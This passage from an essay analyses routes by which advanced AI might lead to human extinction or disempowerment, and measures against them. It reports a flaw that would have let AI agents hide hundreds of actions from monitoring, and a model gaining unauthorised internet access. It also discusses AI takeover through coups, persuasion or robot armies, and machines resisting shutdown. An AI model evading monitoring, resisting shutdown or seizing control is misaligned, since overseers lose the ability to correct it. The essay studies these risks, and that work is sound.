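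In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) used these yield estimates to calculate that most countries would also lose between a quarter and half of their food imports. But they assumed that a country whose harvest falls by 30 per cent also cuts its exports by 30 per cent. Governments would probably cut exports further. India banned most wheat exports in 2022 after a heatwave, even though it was in no danger of famine.

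Even within a country, farmers need a reason to send their crops to the cities. An expert pointed out in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* that farm households respond to economic incentives, and a government can't simply order them to produce. If electronic payments failed, farmers might not accept money at all. During the blackout in Spain, many shops took only cash, but shopkeepers expected the banks to open again the next day. People in cities could starve while grain lay in barns a few hundred kilometres away.

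Factories could make some emergency foods without farms, such as protein from natural gas or sugar from wood. Researchers have studied these foods mainly for disasters such as a nuclear winter, in which crops fail but factories still work. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines an extreme case, in which a country loses all its farming but its infrastructure is undamaged. After a loss of infrastructure, most of these foods would be unavailable too. Moersdorf and colleagues conclude that people would mainly have to return to older ways of farming.

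### Would the survivors recover?

Recovery could be very slow because many repairs depend on other systems that have also stopped working. Moersdorf and colleagues note that large power transformers are often made to order and take one to two years to build. The factories that make them need electricity, steel and food for their staff. If engineers had not restored the grid before the diesel ran out, they would have to finish the repairs without lorries or tractors. A country that had let AI do its maintenance might also have nobody who knew how to make the repairs.

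Neglected infrastructure could cause further harm. Turchin and Denkenberger mention nuclear power stations, stores of spent nuclear fuel and dams, which become dangerous without maintenance and could poison or flood whole regions. But people went on living in most of Ukraine after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, so even many such accidents would be unlikely to make every continent uninhabitable.

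A family with land, seed and clean water can feed itself if the rest of the economy stops. Roughly two billion people depend on small farms today, and many of those farms use little electricity or fuel. Far more people would probably survive than the few thousand needed to revive the species. Turchin and Denkenberger compare civilisation to a living body, in which a very small intervention can kill every cell. The comparison works for a city but not for the species, because a family that can feed itself is less dependent on the economy than a cell is on the body.

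If the machines merely broke down, the result would probably be famine and perhaps collapse, but not extinction. Survivors could plant crops wherever the soil was good. Even if they never rebuilt industry, they could use scrap metal and old books for a long time.

AI systems that kept running without obeying anyone could be worse for survivors than systems that stopped, because they might keep control of the power stations, mines and farmland people needed to rebuild. But they could do so for decades only if they needed no human help with repairs and supplies. Systems that reliable would be unlikely to break down by accident, so the more believable danger is that they would keep working for purposes that no longer included feeding people.

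## What if a small group controls the AI?

Power concentration means that a few people, firms or officials control the decisive AI capabilities and others cannot restrain them. This could be dangerous even if the AI obeyed its owners perfectly, and more obedient AI might increase the danger.

### Why rulers need other people

A dictator who wants to plunder a province needs soldiers to occupy it, clerks to record what people own and drivers to take it away. He also needs the province to keep producing, or he will have nothing to take next year. If he treats people badly enough, they may stop working, refuse orders or overthrow him.

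Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve people largely because they depend on them. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought states became more responsive to their people because they needed taxes and soldiers. States also built schools because they needed educated workers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police.

Companies and other interest groups need people too, and some of those people expose wrongdoing. In 1996 Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, said on American television that the company had manipulated its tobacco to strengthen the effect of nicotine. If AI had done the research, there might have been no former employee who could reveal this.

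If each person a ruler needs for an abusive plan has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99ⁿ for a plan that needs n people. That is about 4 in 100,000 for 1,000 people and about 82 in 100 for 20. A ruler who could use machines to replace 980 of the 1,000 people would therefore be far more likely to carry out the plan.

This assumes that a single refusal stops the plan, which may be true if the plan has to stay secret. A ruler who doesn't need secrecy can carry on without the people who refuse. The last column shows what happens if he can manage without 5 per cent of the people involved.

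| People the plan needs | Chance that nobody refuses | Chance that no more than 5% refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |

In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his roughly 500 men that they could stay out of a massacre of Jews in the Polish village of Józefów. About a dozen accepted at once. Most of the others took part in shooting some 1,500 people. Refusal works better when people refuse together, as members of an elite KGB unit did during the attempted coup in Moscow in 1991. They refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

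An AI system could also refuse, and companies already train chatbots to decline some harmful requests. But a thousand copies of one model would probably all make the same decision, so whoever controlled the training could decide for all of them.

### Three accounts of how power could concentrate

Kulveit and colleagues describe how a state could come to depend less on its citizens without anyone plotting it. The state gets more and more of its taxes from AI companies, so it has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or content. It automates the police and the army, which removes people who might refuse an order and makes protests easier to predict and suppress. AI also drafts and interprets laws, until citizens can't understand them without AI. Each change has an ordinary reason. Rival states are doing the same, and machines cost less than officials, don't take bribes and don't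 build up a following of their own.

For a while, life might improve, with less crime and better public services. People would still vote, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the existing laws meant. In the most extreme version, the state would treat citizens as a nuisance, and people would struggle to keep basic autonomy and dignity. A small group would not necessarily be in charge, because politicians might have little more influence than anyone else.

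In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect powerful people and organisations to keep control of AI, at least for a while, and to lose interest in everyone else. They compare AI to oil. A government funded by taxes gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools, roads and courts, while one funded by oil needs only enough of these to get the oil to a port. If AI did the work, neither governments nor companies would make money from people.

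Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their revenue. In 2022 the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5 per cent of its revenue from company taxes. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. If a country came to rely on AI companies as heavily as Saudi Arabia relies on oil, its government would have much less reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine think AI would have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

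Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe sudden seizures of power in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. An insider at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into models that the army later uses. Or the company's leaders could keep their most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that outsiders might take over an automated army through a cyberattack.

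| Account | How most people lose power | Who gains it | What happens to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues, on states | The state gradually stops needing them | Perhaps nobody in particular | They lose their autonomy |
| *The Intelligence Curse* | Governments and companies stop profiting from them | States, AI companies and owners of land and energy | At worst, they cannot earn enough to live on |
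| *AI-enabled coups* | A few people seize power with AI that obeys them | One leader or a small group | The account is mainly about the seizure itself |

Interest groups could also gain control without a coup. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin imagines an alliance of such groups growing rich by using AI to dominate industries. The alliance floods the public with propaganda, exploits people's reasonable fear of AI and sells governments surveillance systems that suppress dissent. Martin rates permanent worldwide totalitarianism as severe but not very plausible, because totalitarian states are rare. He thinks governments are more likely to become somewhat more authoritarian. He says these ratings are based on intuition.

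AI might make concentrated power last longer. Dictatorships often end when the ruler dies or his generals turn on him. Grey and Segerie quote OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said in 2017 that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". A dictator with loyal machines would no longer be in danger from his generals, but he would still have to choose an heir.

### Do oil states support the comparison?

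Drago and Laine take their most useful example from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both had been poor when their autocrats came to power in the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the figure they give for infants fell only from 263 to 109.

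Rulers who don't need to tax their people may neglect them or look after them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) overlook the second possibility in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* when they write that most people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty. Oman's low child mortality makes that claim doubtful for Oman.

Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers spent money on the people because they feared a revolt. Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that fear, and that a ruler who had bought off his people could go back to repression. If they are right, Oman is weak evidence of how an AI-powered dictatorship would behave.

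Norway is the usual counter-example. Its government has saved over $1.7 trillion of oil money, more than $300,000 per citizen, and Norwegians are among the richest and healthiest people in the world. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Botswana discovered its diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, and has held regular elections ever since. In 2024 the party that had governed for 58 years lost and handed over power peacefully.

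These cases suggest that today's democracies could handle income from AI well, provided their institutions still work when it arrives. But Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and it still taxes its workers and needs them to run the country. We therefore can't learn from Norway how a government would treat people it didn't need at all. The same is true of every other oil state, since even the richest employ large numbers of people, many of them foreigners.

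Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies. That would fit Drago and Laine's argument, which depends on whether the money reaches the rulers.

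### How concentrated is AI?

A few companies dominate the AI industry, but none controls all of it. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026) summarises figures from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. The world's seven largest AI firms are all American, and together they are worth more than twice as much as the next 13. At the end of 2025, the largest AI firms made up roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the value of listed companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but earned only about a tenth of the revenue of listed non-financial companies in the United States and South Korea.

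The ten largest American companies' share of the stock market shows that wealth is concentrated. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the MIT panel's report, treats it as fairly conclusive evidence that power is already centralised. But those companies compete with each other, and their share prices reflect what investors expect. Revenue is a better guide to what companies do now, and with a tenth of it, these ten are still far from running an economy that can do without everyone else.

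Computing power is concentrated too. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled a list of AI supercomputers and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the listed capacity and China 15 per cent. Companies owned about 80 per cent, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The list covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so these shares are rough. Irwin and colleagues point out that most of the leading developers are also American or Chinese.

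The companies behind advanced AI need each other, which limits what any of them can do alone. OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable models but depend on other firms for chips and data centres, according to Hindustan Times. Those firms rely in turn on a few specialists, such as TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the chipmaking machines. Several companies can therefore obstruct a rival, and a government that gained control of one specialist could put pressure on everyone else.

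Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has said he also fears that too few people could control AI, according to Wheatley's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026).

### Could competition and open models keep power dispersed?

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, thinks the structure of the AI market is still unsettled and will depend on how interchangeable AI models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. If models become cheap and interchangeable, many companies could catch up, as drug makers do when a patent expires. If each generation needs more computing power, data and money than the last, only the largest companies will be able to compete. Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four futures Gahntz describes. So even with fierce competition between chatbot companies, a few companies could end up controlling the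 machines that chatbots run on.

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that after a stock market crash the dominant firms could absorb their failed rivals unless regulators act first. Antitrust laws have been used to break up powerful companies before. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the division of Standard Oil, which split into 34 companies. But antitrust laws apply to companies and offer little protection if the group that controls the AI is the government.

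Developers can also release models openly, so that anyone can download and run them. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. With a lag that short, no company could keep a capability to itself for long. However, three months might be enough for a coup if the newest systems were much more capable than the previous ones.

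Open models also do less for people who can't afford to run many copies. A village with an open model and one computer could not compete with a company able to run ten million copies of the same model. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) similarly argues that data available to everyone may most help those with the most computing power.

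Spreading powerful AI widely is also dangerous. Suppose anyone who has a particular AI system could use it to make a catastrophic weapon, and each holder has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of making one and attacking with it, independently of the others. With ten holders, the chance of at least one attack in a year is about 1 per cent. With 1,000 holders it is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 an attack is almost certain. Involving more people makes an abusive plan harder to carry out if the plan needs all of them, but it raises the risk of disaster if any one of them can cause it.

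Martin thinks engineered diseases and cyberattacks are the most worrying weapons of this kind in the near term. He also notes that efforts to stop attackers could concentrate power. A government might need extensive surveillance to find people misusing AI, and might then use that surveillance against its critics.

A society can limit access to dangerous tools to a few people without giving them power over everyone else. For example, a country can keep the most dangerous biological research in a few laboratories while its courts, newspapers and elected officials can still object to what happens there. The worst case would be a few people controlling the dangerous tools without being accountable to anyone.

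### From absolute power to extinction

If a small group controlled all AI and let everyone else die, humanity would not be extinct while the group's members were alive. A group of 10,000, including families, would be twice the Forecasting Research Institute's extinction threshold of 5,000 people. Even a much smaller group might recover. In 1790 fewer than thirty people, most of them mutineers from the *Bounty* and Tahitian women, settled on Pitcairn Island. Murder, drink and illness left only one of the men alive by 1801, yet by 1856 the island had nearly 200 inhabitants. Anyone who argues that a small group could cause extinction therefore has to explain how everyone else would die and how the group itself would then die out.

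The group might simply neglect everyone else, even though feeding them would cost little. Three dollars a day for each of 8.2 billion people comes to about $9 trillion a year, or about 8 per cent of the world's present output. If machines made the economy a hundred times larger and food prices stayed the same, this would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent. The low cost would make generosity easier but not certain. Children in Equatorial Guinea kept dying even though its rulers could have afforded clinics.

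Many people would probably survive neglect alone. Equatorial Guinea's population more than tripled between 1990 and 2020, partly through immigration, even though the government did little for most people. Poor families there could still farm, fish and trade with each other. Neglect would be much deadlier if the group also took the land and water for its machines.

Kaczynski's ruthless elite might kill everyone on purpose, but it would need a motive. Rulers have committed mass murder because they feared a revolt, wanted land or hated a particular group. A ruler whose machines could stop any revolt would have less reason to fear other people, but he would also lose less by killing them. He would already control the weapons and factories that a RAND-style rogue AI would first have to acquire, and he would need few human helpers. He would still have to find every remote community. People who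 commit genocide normally expect to survive with their families and allies, so even complete success would leave a group of survivors.

A small group that controls advanced AI could also be reckless enough to endanger itself along with everyone else. From the 1960s Soviet planners diverted rivers to grow more cotton, and the Aral Sea, once the fourth-largest lake in the world, eventually lost about nine-tenths of its water. The people who fished there couldn't vote the planners out. A small group with far more capable technology might damage the whole planet in pursuit of something just as narrow, such as more computing power or an advantage over a rival. It could also hide its mistakes, as Soviet officials did after anthrax leaked from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. They blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade.

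If the planet became uninhabitable, the rulers would probably outlive everyone else, because they could afford sealed shelters with their own air, water and food. Humanity would then survive only as long as the machines running the shelters worked or the people inside could repair them.

The rulers might also lose control of the AI that had put them in power. In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, one contributor argues that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to seize power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and they couldn't easily have people monitor it. If the systems then killed everyone, the cause would be an AI takeover made possible by people seeking power.

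The ruling group could also lose control more slowly, as later generations forgot how the machines worked. With no independent engineers left to ask, they might not notice a fault until it threatened their food or air.

A small ruling group could also die out by having too few children. With one child per woman, 10,000 people would dwindle to one in about 370 years, compared with about 900 years for eight billion. An accident could wipe out the smaller group much more easily, especially if it lived in one place and relied on the same machines.

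Concentrated power is most dangerous to the species if it first reduces humanity to a few people who cannot look after themselves. But to do that, the rulers would have to kill or starve every community outside their own, including people who had never depended on them.

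## Would people notice and resist, and would the process stay peaceful?

On most of the six routes, people would have years to see that something was going wrong. They could strike, sue, vote for somebody else or smash the machines, and a frightened government could close the data centres. Anyone who expects humanity to die out peacefully has to explain why people would do none of this, or why their resistance would fail. If it failed because someone used force against them, the process would no longer be peaceful.

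### Feedback that holds the danger back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only positive feedback, in which a change leads to more of the same. They leave out negative feedback, which counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating off in a warm room. He mainly criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In both, he says, each loss makes the next more likely, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

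He describes several ways people could change the course of events. They react to what they believe, whether or not it is true. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, whether the public blames AI for a round of redundancies may matter more than whether AI caused them.

People who share a grievance can also organise. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or independence to AI. He thinks workers displaced by AI may be better at organising than those displaced by earlier technologies, because many are highly skilled professionals. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI, and they won some.

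Countries will probably also react differently. The European Union has stricter AI laws and more generous social security than the United States, and China's government tightly controls the technology and public debate about it. AI could therefore spread quickly in one place while another restricts it. People may disagree even within a family. Some will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will feel that AI limits their freedom and try to regain it, a response psychologists call reactance.

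History offers some support for this, though resistance has often failed. Jedlička's best-known example is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and the government sent thousands of soldiers, but the machines still spread. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not come back into use on the same scale.

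Jedlička calls a strong enough reaction a *social singularity*. This is a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, a supposed point at which AI begins to advance so fast that it transforms the world. The reaction has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest does not count. A social singularity could also come before the technological one and prevent it.

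Resistance could also fail. Jedlička allows that people may ignore the warnings, and that a government that crushes a revolt may be stronger for decades afterwards. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. His theory is hard to test because it allows for so many outcomes. It gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but much less reason to think that people would win.

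### Kasirzadeh's chain from small harms to collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one. In the second, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

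Her example is set in 2040 and is called MISTER, after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. AI-made fakes have polluted public debate. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

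Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts cause financial markets to crash, which leads to riots. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes because conditions are so unusual. Every country is occupied with its own problems, so nobody organises a worldwide response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

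Kasirzadeh's story could end in irreversible collapse, but she does not explain how it would kill everyone. It also includes a good deal of fighting between people. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence of how fast harm can spread, but it is weak evidence that recovery would be impossible, since the world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019.

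Jedlička's charge against her is partly unfair. The line in her graph of the danger zigzags because she allows for local recoveries, and she mentions a threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain the damage. Her story also includes many protests, but they never help. Resistance to surveillance leads to more surveillance, and riots make repairs harder. Kulveit and colleagues also mention revolt, but expect automated security forces to suppress it. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would be strong enough, and early enough, to matter.

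### A race between alarm and dependence

An invented example shows why timing is so important. Suppose that AI takes over a tenth of the remaining essential work each year, and that a general strike can stop the process only while people still do at least half of that work. They would fall below half after

ln(2) ÷ ln(1/0.9) ≈ 6.6 years.

Suppose also that 10 per cent of people would join such a strike today, and that their number grows by 20 per cent a year. They would become a majority after

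ln(5) ÷ ln(1.2) ≈ 8.8 years,

about two years too late. If their number grew by 30 per cent a year instead, they would have a majority after 6.1 years, with six months to spare. A modest difference in how fast people become alarmed could therefore decide the outcome. In reality a few thousand engineers might be able to stop a grid without a majority, and voters can act even if nobody needs their labour, but they too might run out of time.

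Competition could keep people from resisting in time, because a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. Short time horizons could have the same effect. Sahoo describes how a run of crises can cost a government the staff who deal with slower problems. Replacing them would take money that is also needed for the next crisis. Citizens could still have a formal right to challenge AI decisions, but few would have the expertise to do it. Sahoo also argues that boycotts and elections offer little protection against cultural change, because they work only if people feel they have lost something.

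Dependence affects people's interests as well as their abilities. Someone whose pension is invested in AI companies may vote against restricting them. Jedlička's AI-loyalists might include many people who dislike AI but would be worse off without it.

These are convincing reasons to expect weak resistance while life is comfortable, but they are much less convincing once people are hungry. Even a government that thinks only a week ahead would notice a food shortage, and people with nothing to eat have little to lose by resisting. Bread riots helped to end France's absolute monarchy in 1789. Comfort and short-sightedness could explain how people lose their influence, but something else would have to prevent them from resisting when they began to starve.

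### Resistance in 2026

People were already resisting AI in 2026, although it had not taken most jobs. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public warning that AI progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI research, in case people need them. This was milder than a call to slow down, which is how ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presents the statement.

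The statement is evidence for both sides. Its signatories were worried mainly about AI research that companies had not yet automated, which fits Jedlická's idea that people act on what they expect. But they also say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited access to the internet, and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. People monitoring these systems may also miss some of what they do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says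 it has repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The company's head, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November along with proposals for new laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

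Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept releasing new models, which the blogger Zvi lists in *AI #195*, a post of 19 November. The post also mentions a protest at Anthropic and attempts to stop AI companies through the courts. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public for the first time that day. This would give more people a financial interest in the company's growth, which could increase the number of loyalists.

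Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November elections to Congress in which 56 per cent of American voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. The poll answer shows that these voters cared about the subject, but not why. They could have been worried about extinction or their electricity bills, or they could have wanted a data centre in their town. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, though a company that can't build in one place may build in another.

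Some politicians want to go much further than the companies. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. President Donald Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might otherwise catch up, and he can veto what Congress passes. In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. There is also little agreement on what to pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

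So people have noticed, and some have acted, but they have delayed particular projects by days or weeks without changing the overall direction. By Jedlička's definition, this is not yet a social singularity. The new Congress has not met, so the elections may still have larger effects.

The events of 2026 are also better evidence about sudden dangers than about slow ones. OpenAI stopped training after an incident that its staff could date and describe, and a data centre is hard to overlook. There might be no such incident if people slowly had fewer children or lost their share of the world's land.

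### Shulman's robot armies

Resistance could make the outcome more violent. Nobody would need to use force against people who accepted every loss, but if people tried to take back farms or power stations, whoever controlled those places would have to give way or fight.

In a 2019 comment on *What failure looks like*, Christiano's essay on two slow ways of losing control to AI, Carl Shulman wrote that the essay's phrasing "systematically misleads readers" into thinking that no robot armies seize the world. He argued that if AI systems run the economy, they will end up controlling or creating its military power too. By then, any effective army will consist of machines. AI systems with the wrong goals could take everything people own, and people would lose even if they all fought on the same side.

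Economic power can turn into military power quickly. The United States had a small army in 1939, but its factories built about 96,000 military aircraft in 1944. Wealth alone, however, is not enough against a government that controls the police. In 2003 the Russian government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, and later broke up his oil company. Shulman's argument therefore depends on soldiers and police being machines that no longer obey people. An AI system that ran every factory in a country would still be vulnerable if human soldiers could walk in and switch it off.

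Christiano conceded that he had failed to make the end state clear, and that "lots of obvious destruction" would be an understatement. He said robot armies are an important aspect of the essay's second part, in which AI systems seek influence for its own sake. He also called the first part misleading in one respect. It describes people gradually losing the ability to steer society, but to an onlooker that period could be very brief.

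Christiano still defended his emphasis on how people lose control. He expects that to happen before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, because AI has easier ways to win than outright war. He argued that readers who picture a war may think unity would save them, when it would only delay the outcome. By the time robots were killing everyone, it would be far too late to prevent it, so he wanted to describe the last period in which people could have acted. Shulman replied that readers need to understand both how people lose control and where that leads, and that Christiano's focus on the first had obscured the second.

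Christiano is right about when people would have to act. But Shulman's point matters more for judging whether extinction could happen without a war, because an account that ends when people lose control doesn't explain how they die.

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, thought AI might not need an army. It could gain control mainly through persuasion and get rid of people as an afterthought. Everyone might even agree to a voluntary "euthanasia" without understanding what it meant. Any fighting might be mostly between humans. This is conceivable, but AI would have to persuade every community, including those that refused to talk to it.

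Shulman also imagined AI systems taking over some countries, perhaps the United States and China, while Japan keeps control of its own AI and robot army. Both kinds of state could then last. If so, resistance could prevent extinction even if it succeeded in only some countries, as long as those countries could defend themselves.

In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #194* quoted a more recent warning from Christiano, who saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". A takeover that soon would leave people far less time to organise than the slow routes would, and a sudden takeover would not be gradual disempowerment.

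### Which routes would end in force?

The six routes differ in how much force they would need to kill the last survivors.

| Route | Could everyone die without force? | Where force might come in |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance and complacency | Only if every community kept having too few children | Against communities that had more |
| Dependence | Not from a shutdown alone, because some people could live without the machines | If people tried to take back land or equipment from machines still running |
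| Loss of confidence in judgement | Yes, if a shared mistake made the planet uninhabitable | Perhaps nowhere |
| Economy stops providing | Only if production made the planet uninhabitable | To keep hungry people away from food and land |
| Failure of control systems | Not from a breakdown alone, because many small farmers would survive | If systems that still worked resisted repair or shutdown |
| Control by a small group | Only if the group ruined the planet, or everyone else died out and then the group did too | Against revolts and remote communities |

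The economic route looks peaceful because people die when they can no longer afford food, but someone has to stop them from taking it. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, soldiers escorted food to the ports while people starved. In an automated economy, machines might guard the fields. If they fired on people who came for food, the violence might be too one-sided to call a war, but it would not count as extinction without a war in the sense used here, because armed machines would be attacking people. The guards could be unarmed if fences and locked gates were enough to keep people out, but starving people usually find a way past them.

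Force might also be necessary against people who had never depended on the economy. A farming village that owned its land could ignore rising prices. To starve it, someone would have to seize the land, cut off its water or spoil the soil. Production hundreds of kilometres away could spoil the soil as a side effect, without any soldiers. But the villagers and everyone else downstream would probably try to stop it if they knew the cause.

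That leaves two ways in which extinction could stay peaceful to the end. Every community could have too few children for centuries, or people could ruin the planet without realising it until it was too late. In the second case, people would have chosen the thing that was killing them, such as a chemical used to cool the planet, so there might be nobody to fight.

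## What would keep these outcomes from happening?

To prevent these outcomes, people would have to interrupt the events that lead to them at some point. They could notice their loss of influence earlier, keep the skills and supplies to survive a breakdown, secure an income that doesn't depend on wages, or stop a few people from using AI in secret. Most proposed measures would take effect years before anyone was in danger of dying. Even so, Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

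### Measuring influence and setting warning levels

Regular measurements could reveal a slow loss of human influence while people can still reverse it. Besides AI's share of the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major company decisions are made mostly by AI, how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws have become. They would also track AI's role in lobbying, because lobbying turns economic power into political power.

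Someone also has to decide how bad a measurement must be to require action. Sahoo's index of human influence over culture has four parts, one of which measures how diverse AI-made culture is. If any part fell by more than a set number of percentage points within 12 months, regulators would have to investigate, and the AI companies would bear the burden of proof.

Sahoo leaves that number open. If it were five points a year, a part of the index that fell by four points a year could drop from 80 to 40 per cent in ten years without triggering an investigation. A fixed minimum would catch such a slow decline. Sahoo proposes one for diversity, and also proposes that citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, review their rules whenever a part of the index crosses a warning level.

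Statistical offices already publish birth rates and labour's share of output, so some of this monitoring would cost little. But nobody knows where the tipping points are, so any warning level would be partly a guess. Governments can also ignore a warning level. In 2003 France and Germany broke the European Union's limit on budget deficits, and the other countries' finance ministers did not penalise them.

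### Practising without the machines

Regular practice would shorten the time people need to take over from a failed AI, and rules could require it, as they do in aviation. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on an Air France airliner, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. It crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Since 2019 American airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand without reliable speed readings and to recover from a full stall.

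American and European rules similarly require power companies to test the power stations that can restart a dead grid at least once every three years. Manual skills have also worked in a real emergency. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers went to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored the electricity within about six hours.

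A government could require every company that provides an essential service to run it without AI for one day a year and publish the result. In the invented country that needs 200 grid operators, keeping them at $150,000 each would cost $30 million a year, or $3 for each of ten million households. That is cheap for a country, but the rule would have to apply to every company, or competitors that didn't keep their operators would undercut those that did.

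Competition between countries is harder to deal with. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value is lost to a limit on AI, the stronger the incentive to get around it. If only some countries accept such limits, the economies in which people have the least influence may become the most powerful. The researchers therefore expect limits to be mostly temporary measures. A system can also become too complicated for people to run manually, though a yearly test would at least show when that had happened.

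### Backups with different faults

A backup that shares no faults with the main system can make a total failure far less likely, as in the example of the water company. NASA used such a backup on the Space Shuttle. Four of the shuttle's computers ran the same flight software, and a fifth ran software written by a different company. The fifth never had to take over in flight.

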